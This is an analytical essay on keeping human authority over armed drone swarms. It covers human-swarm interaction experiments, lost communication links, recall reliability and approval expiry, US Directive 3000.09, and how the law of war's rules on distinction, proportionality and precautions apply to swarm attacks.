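Katia Sycara, Phillip Walker and their colleagues have studied people steering a whole swarm directly and steering it through leaders, but in separate experiments, so the results don't show which method works better. In the 2012 experiment on delayed commands, each person broadcast a direction to the whole swarm, while in the leader experiments the person controlled selected robots and the rest followed.

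*Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amirpour Amraii and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways for a leader's movement to spread through a swarm. In one, each robot copied the leader, or a neighbor that had already copied it. In the other, each robot matched the average speed and direction of its neighbors. Copying was significantly more effective, but averaging had some advantages at lower speeds and in keeping the swarm together.

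*Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amirpour Amraii and colleagues, 2014) tested swarms whose leaders could change during the mission. It varied the maximum number of links, or hops, between a robot and its nearest leader. The number of goals reached dropped sharply when the limit rose from one hop to two, but the difference between two and three wasn't statistically significant. A related study, *Control of swarms with multiple leader agents*, found no significant further drop at four hops. The robots' sensing errors gave participants more trouble when there were fewer leaders.

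In the swarm of 24 drones, every follower is one hop from its squad's leader. If that leader crashes and the squad has to receive its orders through another squad's drones, the operator's control may get noticeably worse. Copying makes followers respond best to a person's commands, but it would also make them follow a leader's mistakes most closely, a drawback that a steering task doesn't reveal.

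The operators in the 2014 experiment did just as well when the swarm sent back less information. This is encouraging for flying with poor radio links, but steering a swarm across a field doesn't require seeing much of what is there.

### When waiting works better

The fan-out formula assumes that a robot does worse the longer the operator ignores it. In the opposite case, called neglect benevolence, a swarm does better for a while if left alone. Verbruggen gives the example of a swarm that has partly broken up, where an operator who keeps ordering it to regroup may break it up further.

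In the 2012 experiment, people who faced a 10-second delay each way usually gave a second order before they could see the effect of the first. They had to wait 20 seconds to see the result of changing the robots' direction. Walker and colleagues found that people waited longer than that only 27% of the time before ordering the robots to adjust their spacing.

Other experiments suggest that human intervention helps most in complicated surroundings. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 32 people direct between 50 and 200 simulated robots, either by selecting groups of them or by placing virtual beacons that influenced any robot nearby. Selecting groups generally worked better and was better suited to large swarms. A simple swarm with no human control beat the operators in open terrain, but the operators adapted better when there were obstacles. Walker, Nunnally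 and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, likewise found that swarms needed some human influence in complex environments, but that beyond a certain point more influence made performance worse.

An operator can be right to wait before changing a swarm's direction, but an order to cancel a strike has to go out at once, even if it scatters the formation. An army therefore shouldn't make waiting a general rule. A good interface would treat the two kinds of command differently. It might show whether the swarm has settled since the last steering command, but the stop button should work whether or not it has. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating whether a swarm has settled from the time since that command, the accuracy of the swarm's direction and how well it holds together.

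Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that need constant control or time-critical decisions, which would include many military tasks. This conclusion seems too broad for a swarm that attacks only what a person has approved, because a drone can often wait for approval. But it is a strong objection to any design that relies on a person to veto an attack at the last second.

### Trusting a leader's proposals

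Verbruggen expects people under the pressure of combat to trust machines sometimes too much and sometimes too little. An operator who trusts a swarm leader too much may approve harmless vehicles as targets, while one who trusts it too little may reject real launchers or study them until they drive away.

Over-trust can cancel out the benefit of better software and could even leave civilians slightly worse off. In the box with 100 harmless vehicles, a leader with a 5% error rate proposes five of them as targets. An alert operator who catches 90% of these errors lets through 0.5 on average. Suppose an upgrade cuts the leader's error rate to 1%, so it proposes only one harmless vehicle. If the operator has come to rely on the list and now catches only 30% of the errors, an average of 0.7 get through. The catch rates are invented to illustrate the effect.

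The commanders in the Swarm Forge trial rejected the white pickups, so people don't approve everything. But those vehicles were outside the permitted area, which is easy to check on a map. A truck of the right size, parked where intelligence staff expect a launcher, would be a much harder test of an operator's judgment.

Boredom also makes a swarm harder to supervise. Verbruggen notes that supervising a system is less tiring than controlling it directly, but that attention can drift and people need time to understand the situation when they have to step in. For example, after 25 quiet minutes, an operator may have ten seconds to decide what to do about a vehicle on a road they had stopped watching.

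During exercises, armies could measure over-trust by including known harmless vehicles among the machine leader's proposed targets and counting how many the operators approve. A commander would learn more from that count than from a record showing that a person approved every strike.

### Experiments without lives at stake

Laboratory experiments are good for comparing interfaces, because the same people can try two displays on the same task. They can also reveal operators' limits, because if people lose track of 24 dots in a quiet room, they probably won't do better in a command post under fire.

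These studies can't show how someone will behave when approving a strike may kill a family and refusing it may get soldiers killed. Fear might make an operator approve too quickly, or the thought of killing might make them hesitate too long. The participants also often had little training. Walker's 21 volunteers practiced for ten minutes, and Hunt's were members of the public who took part online.

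OFFSET came closer to military conditions. Days at the site averaged 13.5 hours, and the control room was so cold that the team had to warm the hand controllers. But one operator gave the maximum stress rating about 15 minutes before the shift that the official visitors came to watch. Stress also seemed to inflate the sensors' estimate of physical workload. In combat, it would be even harder to tell from a high heart rate whether an operator was overworked or afraid.

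### Changes to the interface

The OFFSET operators did best when they could choose a prepared play and let the software pick the vehicles. It also helped to summarize each robot's condition with an icon and hide information the operators didn't need. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) reports that operators in an experiment had a lower workload when they influenced the swarm by placing "mediators" in the environment. In *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (2022), Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues built a touchscreen on which a player draws areas for the swarm to seek or avoid. The same drawing works for 6, 12 or 24 simulated robots, so the player doesn't have to plan for each one.

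These are good ways to direct movement, but drawing an area in which drones may attack is class approval. Hiding clutter has a similar risk, because a parked bus that is irrelevant to planning a route may be the most important thing on the screen when the operator is approving a strike beside it.

Chen and colleagues tested a more selective approach, in which software plans the work of a simulated rescue swarm and asks the operator for confirmation or guidance only when certain events occur. Compared with other systems, it reduced the operator's interventions by 77% and physiological stress by 49%. In an 11-minute mission with 40 robots, one operator still performed 140 operations, about one every five seconds, most often to identify or verify what the robots had found.

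That is a sensible division of labor for an attack too, with software handling the routes and a person checking what is there. But confirming a fire in a simulation takes much less care than approving a strike. If half of those 140 operations had been target reviews of 10 seconds each, the reviews would have taken 700 seconds, longer than the whole mission.

Adding a second operator does not always reduce the workload. When the two OFFSET operators divided the town between them, one said the workload fell, but the other felt it rise because they had to talk more and work out which of them had caused what near the boundary between their areas.

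A simpler measure for strike approvals would be to limit the swarm to the operator's pace. At 10 seconds per review, the swarm leader would send no more than six drones a minute to strike and hold the others back until the operator was ready. The waiting drones would drain their batteries and might be shot down, and the limit would defeat the purpose of an attack meant to overwhelm air defenses with simultaneous strikes. A commander who needs all 24 strikes within one minute would have to bring in more reviewers, accept approvals given earlier, or let most of the strikes go ahead without a final review.

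## What happens to human authority when communications fail

When a swarm loses contact with its operator, the drones keep the approvals they received, but nobody can withdraw them. The drones follow whatever response someone chose before launch. In civil aviation, a lost link is a break between one aircraft and its control station. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, describes guidance meant to make the response to a lost link comparable to existing procedures for lost radio contact. A swarm also has links between its drones, and the link that breaks determines which decisions people can no longer make.

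### Three places where the link can break

Suppose the operator of the 24 drones loses contact with all four swarm leaders in minute 12. The leaders can still reach their followers, so the swarm can search, divide the work and strike as well as before, but the operator can no longer approve a target, veto a strike, shrink the box or call off the attack. If each strike needs the operator's approval, the attack stops. If the operator was on the loop, with strikes going ahead unless vetoed, every strike now goes ahead and the operator is out of the loop.

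A break between the leader and its followers is harder to notice than one between the operator and the leader, because the operator still receives the leader's data and the leader still confirms orders. The operator can remove a vehicle from the leader's target list and see it disappear from the screen while a follower that never received the change keeps flying toward the vehicle.

In the third case, one part of the swarm loses contact with another. The operator may still reach both parts, one or neither.

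| Break | What people can no longer do | What the drones can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Between operator and leaders | Approve new targets, veto strikes, change the limits or cancel the attack | Anything their pre-set response allows |
| Between leader and followers | Change or withdraw, through the leader, what the followers have already received | Followers can finish their last task |
| Between parts of the swarm | Rely on an order to one part reaching the other, or on a shared count of strikes | Each part can carry on separately |

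A link can also fail in one direction, or become too weak for pictures while short messages still get through. To approve a strike, the operator has to receive a picture and send an answer. A stop order is one short message, so it can get through on a link that is too weak for approvals.

The drones also need a rule for when silence counts as a lost link. Operators of Swarmer's drones in Ukraine can transmit only once a minute, so a swarm like theirs can't treat every 30 seconds of silence as a failure. But suppose a swarm waits 60 seconds before declaring the link lost, and each strike follows a 10-second countdown unless someone vetoes it. If the link breaks, every countdown that starts in the first 50 seconds will end in a strike that nobody could stop. It would be safer to let a strike proceed only after the operator's station confirms receiving the countdown. The confirmation would show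 that someone could have vetoed the strike, but not that anyone was watching.

### Five responses to a lost link

Suppose the operator has approved three launchers as targets and the swarm has destroyed one of them when contact fails in minute 12. The box still holds nine launchers, two of them approved, and 100 harmless vehicles.

| Pre-set response | What happens next | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
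| Return | The drones fly home and both approved launchers survive | Armed drones fly back toward friendly troops, if they have enough battery left |
| Wait | The drones circle until contact returns | Batteries drain, the approvals age, and the drones need a second response for when time runs out |
| Abort | The drones end the attack at once and come down without detonating | The enemy may recover them, and live warheads may lie on the ground |
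| Finish only approved targets | The drones attack the two remaining launchers | Nobody can stop a strike if an ambulance pulls up |
| Go on selecting | The drones attack whatever their software identifies as a launcher | With the leader's error rates from earlier, they would attack about seven launchers and five harmless vehicles |

Returning and aborting have their own risks. A 2018 presentation on unmanned-system safety, published by NDIA, a US defense industry association, lists unsafe returns to base and loss of the vehicle to the enemy among the typical hazards.

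Choosing among these responses is a decision about authority, even if it looks like a technical setting. If the swarm keeps selecting targets, the commander in this example has given list approval for when communications are good and class approval for when they are bad. The enemy can then switch the swarm from list approval to class approval by jamming it. If the swarm aborts instead, the enemy can end the attack by jamming it. The commander should therefore choose the response for each mission and state it in the order. In the Lieber Institute article, Oktenli wants legal reviewers to be able to say, before a swarm flies, where humans exercise judgment in each mode of operation. Flying without a link is one of those modes, and DARPA's CODE aircraft probably selected their own targets in it.

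A commander can also combine the responses. The swarm might wait two minutes, strike only approved targets that a drone has kept in view, and then fly home. If contact returns in the meantime, the swarm should report what it has done and request new approvals, because the operator did not see what happened during the break.

### How an approval goes out of date

A vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers 5 km in 10 minutes. If it can drive in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 78 square kilometers, more than six times the area of the 12-square-kilometer box. It could have driven the 5 km from corner to corner of the box, or left it. Its approved position no longer helps the drones find it, so a strike depends on the machine recognizing the target.

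The table shows how quickly this happens. It assumes the 100 harmless vehicles are spread evenly over the box, the approved launcher started near the middle and is still inside, and the software recognizes the launcher 80% of the time and misidentifies 5% of harmless vehicles.

| Time since a drone last saw the launcher | Distance it may have moved | Harmless vehicles in the search area | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
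|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 seconds | 0.25 km | 1.6 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 minute | 0.5 km | 6.5 | 0.3 | 71% |
| 2 minutes | 1 km | 26 | 1.3 | 38% |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 100 (the whole box) | 5 | 14% |

After 10 minutes, the known position no longer rules out the other vehicles, although the software is as good as it was after 30 seconds. The real decline could be slower than the table shows, because vehicles mostly keep to roads and a launcher's crew may need time to pack up. It could also be faster, because the table leaves out the nine other launchers that the software could confuse with the approved one.

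The clock for a moving target should therefore start when a drone last saw it, which may be long before or after the approval. If a commander accepts at most 100 meters of uncertainty about a vehicle's position, a drone can lose sight of a vehicle moving at 30 km/h for only 12 seconds. If the drone never loses sight of the vehicle, its known position stays current. Oktenli cites a related warning from Richard Moyes, who leads the disarmament group Article 36, that human decision-making stops being meaningful if people don't know how current a machine's information is.

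In the example of the tank formation that scatters within 20 minutes, each tank could be 10 km away by then if it moved at 30 km/h. According to Just Security, letting the swarm hunt for the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment. The swarm might still find the right tanks, but the person who approved the attack would have contributed little more than a description of them.

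A bunker can't move, so an approval to strike it stays valid longer. But refugees can still move in nearby, friendly troops can advance into the strike area, or the two sides can agree to a ceasefire. Tracking the target closely doesn't protect against any of these changes. A time limit on the approval reduces the risk, but the commander has to guess before launch how quickly the situation will change.

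### When a new leader inherits an old approval

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a launcher in minute 5, with a limit of 10 minutes, and the swarm leader crashes in minute 12. If its successor restarts the 10-minute limit when it takes over, the approval lasts until minute 22 instead of minute 15, and each later change of leader could extend it further. Recording when the approval ends, rather than how long it lasts, avoids this.

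Up-to-date information about the target is harder to pass on. The old leader may have tracked the launcher continuously, but the new leader may have last received its position four minutes ago, which leaves a circle of 12.6 square kilometers to search. A strike by the new leader would depend far more on recognition software, even though the approval is the same.

A cautious rule would let a successor inherit only the targets that a drone in its squad still has in view. If the operator's link is also down, the squad would have to leave the other targets alone. An army that finds this too restrictive could let the successor search for a lost vehicle, but the army should treat a match as a new target that needs its own approval.

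### One approval and two leaders

Suppose the commander has limited the swarm to three targets, and a ridge then cuts off squads one and two from squads three and four. One leader takes charge in each half. Both hold the same valid approval and count only their own strikes, so the swarm can hit six targets while each leader stays within its limit.

If a swarm splits in two while working from a list of named vehicles, neither half can add targets, but both may attack the same vehicle. The second drone might arrive several minutes after the first, when people are helping the wounded.

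No published account of the tests described earlier mentions a split like this. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare drones that predict one another's moves to soldiers who have practiced a battle drill and can move together without talking. Such predictions could keep each half in its own part of the box, but neither half can reliably predict how many launchers the other has found and struck.

One solution is to divide the permission among the squads before launch. With a maximum of three targets, three squads could receive one strike each and the fourth none. The swarm could then not exceed three strikes however it broke up, but a squad that found two launchers might be allowed to attack only one. Another solution is to let only the part of the swarm that can still reach the operator use the permission, so that no part attacks if none can reach the operator.

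Letting the larger part continue seems reasonable for uneven splits, but neither part is larger if the swarm splits 12 and 12. A drone that loses contact with 12 others also can't detect whether they are behind a hill or have been shot down, so it can't determine whether they are still using the approval. I expect commanders to prefer the divided permission because they can check it before takeoff.

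### When a recall reaches only some drones

The law of war can require people to cancel an attack, so they need a recall order that works. Suppose the operator broadcasts one to the 20 armed followers, and each has a 90% chance of receiving it. If the failures are independent, all 20 receive it only 12% of the time, and on average two drones miss it and continue the attack. Even if each has a 99% chance, at least one misses the order in 18% of recalls.

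Repeating the message helps if the failures are brief and random. If each try has an independent 90% chance of reaching a given drone, three tries would get the recall to all 20 drones about 98% of the time. But a drone behind a hill may miss all three.

If the recall instead goes through the four swarm leaders, and each has a 90% chance of receiving it and always reaches its followers, the whole swarm gets the order 66% of the time. The average number of armed drones that miss it is still two, but they now miss it in groups of five.

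A recall that reaches only some of the drones can also cause the swarm to send a replacement. If one drone turns back from a launcher, the drones that missed the order may treat it as lost and send another. The recall should therefore cancel the attack on the launcher, and every drone that receives it should relay the cancellation to the others. Verbruggen cites researchers who think it may be difficult to abort a mission if an emergent swarm behaves dangerously.

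If drones can't receive a recall order, their approval to attack has to expire on its own. The operator's station could renew it every two minutes, and any drone that didn't receive the renewal would stop attacking. The operator could then recall the swarm by not renewing the approval, and every drone would stop within two minutes. Renewal should require a deliberate act by the operator, since automatic renewal would show only that the station's radio works. The drawback is that jamming would also stop the attack.

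### The communications clause in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon once had a written rule for this situation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original Directive 3000.09, required a design that, in the event of "degraded or lost communications," "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorized operator had already selected them. A drone that lost its link could finish an approved attack but couldn't choose new targets.

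The clause applied to semi-autonomous weapons on board or integrated with unmanned platforms. It would cover a swarm of armed drones that attacks only targets an operator has selected, but not a missile on a crewed aircraft or a weapon that the Pentagon had approved as autonomous from the start.

The clause helped define which weapons could go through the ordinary approval process. Weapons intended for uses outside that definition needed permission from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon could therefore still have approved a drone that chose new targets after losing contact, but only with those officials' permission.

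The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, omits the clause. Two other provisions partly serve the same purpose. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function autonomously, so a swarm designed to select new targets when jammed would normally need the review. Tests must also give sufficient confidence that a weapon completes its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". The 2012 version of that rule mentioned time but not area.

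These provisions are less direct than the old clause, which specified what a drone must not do when its link failed. The new text depends on what the designers intended and what the commander wanted, so a swarm that has lost contact may still comply if it stays within its assigned area and time limit. The 2023 text is stricter on another point, because a general class or specific type of target does not count as a "specific target group". An order to attack any launcher in the area would therefore make the swarm an autonomous weapon, whether or not its link works.

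Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, called the 2023 update "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense. That suggests the Pentagon didn't mean to relax the rule on lost links, but Horowitz was describing the update as a whole.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive again and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have been published by early December. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the secretary must report and explain any change to the congressional defense committees within 30 days, so Congress may learn of a new lost-link rule before the public does.

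### The argument from jamming

The military argument for onboard autonomy starts from the fact that communication links fail in war. Verbruggen cites research that in most situations operators can't expect reliable communication with every drone, even before an enemy interferes. Oktenli cites analysts at IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, who have documented a steady move toward onboard autonomy as electronic warfare cuts drones off from their operators. If a swarm always stops when it loses its link, a jammer protects every launcher within its range, and those launchers can keep shooting down crewed aircraft.

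The Congressional Research Service reports that some believe autonomous weapons could operate where poor communications might stop traditional ones. It adds that senior US defense officials have said the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

A weapon can be made to stop when its link fails, so jamming doesn't force anyone to let machines choose targets. Stopping still has military disadvantages, though. The 2023 directive acknowledges this tension by stating that reducing failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets."

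A jammed drone needs software to fly, avoid the other drones and follow its target, but it can do all of this without choosing a new target. Both sides sometimes miss this distinction because they treat autonomy as a single thing. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. Jamming in the last part of the flight would therefore not stop the attack, and a person would still have chosen the target.

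Evidence that armies have let drones attack without a human operator is disputed. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones being used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

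When jamming cuts the link to a drone, whether the drone still attacks the target a person chose depends partly on where the link fails. Suppose the target is a vehicle moving at 30 km/h and the link fails when the drone is 3 km away. A drone flying at 20 meters per second needs 150 seconds to cover that distance, and the vehicle can travel 1.25 km in that time. A drone flying at 60 meters per second needs 50 seconds, and the vehicle can travel about 400 meters. If the drone can see the vehicle when the link fails, it can follow it the rest of the way. If it can't, it has to search for the vehicle again and decide whether it has found the right one.

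The argument that jamming justifies letting a swarm attack without human approval of each target is strongest when a launcher comes out of hiding after the link has failed. No person can approve that target in time, so a swarm that attacks only approved targets will leave it alone. A commander who can't accept that would have to approve launchers as a class before sending the swarm, for a small area and a few minutes. That is much easier to justify on an empty desert road than in a town, where an enemy could place a jammer beside a market and leave the swarm to choose among the vehicles parked there.

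## What counts as one attack, and who decides on it, under the law of war

A commander who approves launchers as a class of target makes one decision, and the swarm may then carry out eight strikes over half an hour. Lawyers can describe this as one attack or as eight. If it is eight, someone has to judge each vehicle and its surroundings, and a single decision before launch may not be enough. If it is one, the commander can weigh the whole mission at once, and the danger to one apartment building may count for little in the total.

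*Ordering Human–Other Relationships* (Arvidsson and Sjöstedt, 2023) finds that the law of war does not specifically recognize or regulate swarms, so lawyers have to apply general rules, most of them written in the 1970s. The most convincing reading is that what counts as one attack differs from rule to rule. People have to verify every target separately, but they may weigh the civilian harm from several strikes together if the strikes depend on one another.

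### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The main text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition does not limit how long an attack lasts or how many weapons it involves, so it fits both descriptions of the swarm's mission.

Under the rule of distinction in Articles 48 and 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A working missile launcher normally meets both conditions, while a burned-out one normally does not, even if its shape still matches the swarm's target profile.

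Article 51(5)(a) bans bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as a single one when they lie in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. For example, it bans shelling a whole district because it contains two barracks and a fuel depot. Article 51(5)(b), the proportionality rule, forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

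Article 57 requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack." They must do everything feasible to verify the targets, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and not launch an attack if they expect excessive harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

Article 57 also requires that an attack "be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This clause doesn't specify who must act, which matters a good deal once a swarm is in the air.

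### Which rules bind states outside the treaty

The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but they are bound by most of the same rules under customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding. The International Court of Justice called distinction an "intransgressible" principle of custom in 1996, as Dinstein notes in *Legitimate Military Objectives Under the Current Jus in Bello*. Proportionality is also custom, in civil wars as well as wars between states, according to Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a rule from a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ban on area bombardment corresponds to Rule 13 of that study, according to a written submission by the ICRC (2020), and the duties on precautions correspond to Rules 14 to 24, according to The Practical Guide to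 Humanitarian Law.

Gillard (2018) writes in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that nobody has disputed that proportionality is customary law, but the customary rule may not be identical to the Protocol's. Gillard adds that the definition of attack in Article 49 does not necessarily reflect custom. The Protocol covers air strikes on land targets, and the ICRC's online casebook raises the question of whether the same rules bind the important air powers that never joined the Protocol. A state outside the treaty therefore has nearly the same duties, with slightly more room to argue about what counts as an attack.

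### The case for one attack and the case for eight

The best argument for treating the mission as one attack comes from states' declarations. Gillard lists ten states, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada, that made essentially the same statement when they ratified the Protocol, saying that they judge military advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. The United States and Israel have taken similar positions.

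Gillard turns this into a practical test. A strike is the whole attack if its advantage does not depend on anything else, but if other acts contribute to that advantage, the whole operation is the attack. In one of Gillard's examples, which is very close to the swarm's mission, the value of hitting one anti-aircraft site may depend on hitting the others nearby, so a commander should assess the strikes on all of them together. Another example is Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception in the Second World War, in which attacks around the Pas de Calais only made sense as a distraction from the Normandy landings. A squad of drones that strikes a distant radar to draw attention away from the main target would be using the same tactic on a smaller scale.

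Gillard quotes three legal scholars, Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who define an attack as the coordinated violence of a particular military formation in a particular operation, rather than the act of each soldier in it. A swarm fits that description well, since its drones are by definition coordinated. But the three scholars also accept that a lone sniper or a single bomber can carry out an attack.

The first argument for counting eight attacks is that those declarations concern only military advantage. Gillard points out that the separate parts of an operation may still be distinct attacks under the other rules, and that each must be aimed at a military objective, so destroying seven real launchers doesn't make it lawful to hit a farmer's truck. The text also makes a target's status depend on the circumstances at the time, and a launcher that qualifies in minute 3 may be a wreck by minute 25.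 Finally, a swarm that searches for 29 minutes and strikes in the 30th commits no act of violence until it strikes.

A commander could also abuse this grouping by hiding one indefensible strike in a mission with seven defensible ones. In *Explosive Weapons with Wide Area Effects*, the ICRC says the "attack as a whole" is a finite operation with defined limits, not the entire war effort. That prevents a commander from justifying any strike on the grounds that it helps win the war, but still leaves the commander much freedom to decide where one mission ends. Gillard's test is a better safeguard because it requires a military reason for grouping the strikes.

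Some lawyers have tried to count the harm from separate attacks together. In 2000, a trial chamber of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that a series of borderline attacks might be unlawful because of their cumulative harm. Gillard finds little support for this. If a commander sends out a swarm every night and kills two civilians each time, the growing total alone wouldn't violate the proportionality rule, but the pattern could show that the precautions were inadequate.

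The table shows what follows for the swarm.

| Question | What people have to judge | Is one decision before launch enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target military? | Each vehicle | Only if they have identified every vehicle and nothing important changes |
| Are there separate targets in a town? | Each clearly separate target | Only if the plan attacks them separately |
| Is the civilian harm excessive? | Strikes that depend on one another, taken together | It may be, if the expected harm and advantage stay the same |
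| Could another method reduce the harm? | The plan and each strike | Rarely, because better options may appear during the flight |
| Should the attack stop? | Whatever remains of it | No |

Class approval is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets. At the error rates used earlier, a machine leader working alone would list eight launchers and five harmless vehicles. If the operator had a good link and enough time to look at 13 pictures, a commander who let the swarm strike without that check could hardly claim to have done everything feasible. The argument is weaker if the link is down and the launchers are about to fire, since what is feasible depends on the situation. But whoever bought a swarm without a usable video link, or sent it out with too few operators, also helped determine what was feasible.

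### Eight launchers and an air corridor

Suppose staff have found eight launchers in the box, six in open fields and two beside apartment buildings. They expect each strike beside the apartments to kill six civilians and the strikes in the fields to kill none. The commander wants to open a corridor for crewed aircraft. Real estimates are much rougher, and Gillard warns that nobody can quantify either side of the assessment with mathematical precision.

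The eight strikes together are expected to kill 12 civilians, or 1.5 per launcher. No single strike matches that average, because all the danger is to the people in two buildings. A commander who sees only the average won't notice this.

Whether the commander may rely on the total depends on whether destroying only some of the launchers would help. If each launcher destroyed makes flying somewhat safer, each strike has its own advantage. For each of two strikes, the commander then has to justify six deaths by the loss of one launcher, and the harmless strikes in the fields can't offset those deaths. But if one surviving launcher would keep the corridor closed, destroying the other seven achieves very little, and the commander may weigh all 12 deaths against opening the corridor.

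| Comparison | Expected deaths | Advantage | When it is right |
|---|---:|---|---|
| One strike in the fields | 0 | One launcher fewer | If each launcher matters by itself |
| One strike beside the apartments | 6 | One launcher fewer | If each launcher matters by itself |
| All eight strikes | 12 | An open corridor | If the corridor needs all eight |
| One strike beside the apartments | 6 | An open corridor | Never, because it counts the whole gain and half the deaths |

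The last row breaks a rule that Gillard considers essential: the harm and the advantage have to cover the same set of strikes.

Many real cases will fall between these two. For example, the aircraft might be able to take a slightly longer route that only the six launchers in the fields can reach. If that route offers a similar advantage, Article 57 favors attacking only those six. Air planners can work out whether such a route exists, but a drone can't tell from its camera.

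The commander also has to consider how likely the corridor is. Gillard treats the likelihood of an advantage as one factor in its weight. If each launcher has an independent 90% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The commander would then have to weigh the 12 expected deaths against a 43% chance of a corridor.

The order of the strikes can change the expected harm more than any refinement of the estimate. Suppose the swarm attacks the six launchers in the fields first and goes on to the apartments only if it has destroyed all six. It has a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of destroying them all, so in nearly half of these missions nobody near the apartments is in danger. Expected deaths fall from 12 to about 6.4, and the chance of opening the corridor stays at 43%.

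Because Article 57 requires feasible precautions in the choice of methods, a commander would need a good reason to reject this sequence. One may be that the first explosions could warn the crews beside the apartments, who might drive off or start shooting down drones. In some swarms, though, nobody would choose the sequence. An auction based on flying time sends drones to the apartments first if they are closer. Even when a person has already approved the targets, the seemingly technical step of assigning tasks can here determine whether civilians die in an operation that fails to open the corridor.

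The military advantage must be concrete and direct, but Gillard and the ICRC agree that indirect civilian harm also counts if it is foreseeable. Gillard's example is a strike on a power station that stops water purification and causes disease. Striking the generator that also runs a village's water pump could cause similar harm. Under result approval, the commander could assess that harm before launch only by foreseeing that the swarm might choose the generator. This is a strong legal objection to using result approval near civilians.

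### Who has to call off the attack

Suppose the swarm has destroyed four launchers in the fields when a fifth drives out of the box and escapes, so the corridor can no longer open. The two strikes beside the apartments would now kill 12 people and achieve only the destruction of two launchers. If that is excessive, the duty to cancel applies. But a drone watching the apartments would detect no change, because the launcher that a person approved is still there.

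The drone that detected the fifth launcher leaving may belong to another squad. A person or software has to connect its report with the reason for striking beside the apartments. If the order lists the eight vehicles but not the reason for destroying them, the operator may not realize that the attack is no longer justified.

A speaker at a 2021 roundtable in Sanremo describes precautions as a continuous duty that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes through it (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021). The speaker places this duty on people who have both the authority and the practical ability to take precautions. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a particular level of command, but the speaker sees no reason to read the Protocol that way.

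The speaker's interpretation makes much more sense for a swarm, because the operator may be a junior soldier and still be the only person able to stop a strike in time. If the operator has to find a senior officer first, the drone may reach its target before the officer answers. An army could let the operator cancel any strike alone and require the commander's permission only to resume it.

While the link is lost, nobody can cancel the attack. A commander could argue that the duty to cancel then lapses, as it does for a gunner who can't recall a shell. The comparison is reasonable for a drone in its last ten seconds of flight, but much less convincing for a swarm that will keep searching for another 25 minutes, because a family has far more time to arrive or a launcher to leave. The duty to choose methods carefully also applied when the commander chose a weapon that nobody could stop without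 a link.

A person can make part of the later decision in advance. The order might allow the strikes beside the apartments only after the swarm has confirmed that the other six launchers are destroyed. If the fifth launcher escaped, those strikes would stay forbidden even if the swarm had no link. This works only for changes that someone thought of before takeoff, and a drone may mistake a damaged launcher for a destroyed one.

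### Pollard's argument that many swarm attacks would be unlawful

In *Regulating armed swarms under international law*, the British legal scholar Mike Pollard (2024) classifies a swarm as a "bombardment", based on the rule that states must interpret treaties in good faith and give the words their ordinary meaning. Pollard judges the swarm's legality at the moment when a military decision-maker authorizes its deployment, and concludes that a significant number of autonomous swarm deployments would violate Article 51(5)(b). In an earlier conference paper, *Regulating armed drone swarms under international law*, Pollard (2023) concedes that the argument can't support a complete ban.

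The abstracts of both works cite Article 51(5)(b), but the word "bombardment" appears in Article 51(5)(a). The proportionality rule in 51(5)(b) covers every attack, so it applies whether or not a swarm is called a bombardment. Under 51(5)(a), that label could determine whether the attack is lawful. The ICRC's submission describes the ban on area bombardment as absolute and not subject to feasibility, so a commander who violated it couldn't argue that the corridor justified the attack.

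Calling a swarm attack a bombardment is defensible because the Protocol doesn't define the word and the ban covers bombardment "by any methods or means". But 20 drones that each fly to a particular vehicle are quite different from 20 shells scattered across a neighborhood. The ban also applies only if the attacker treats clearly separate targets as one and civilians are concentrated in the area, so it doesn't cover an attack in an empty desert.

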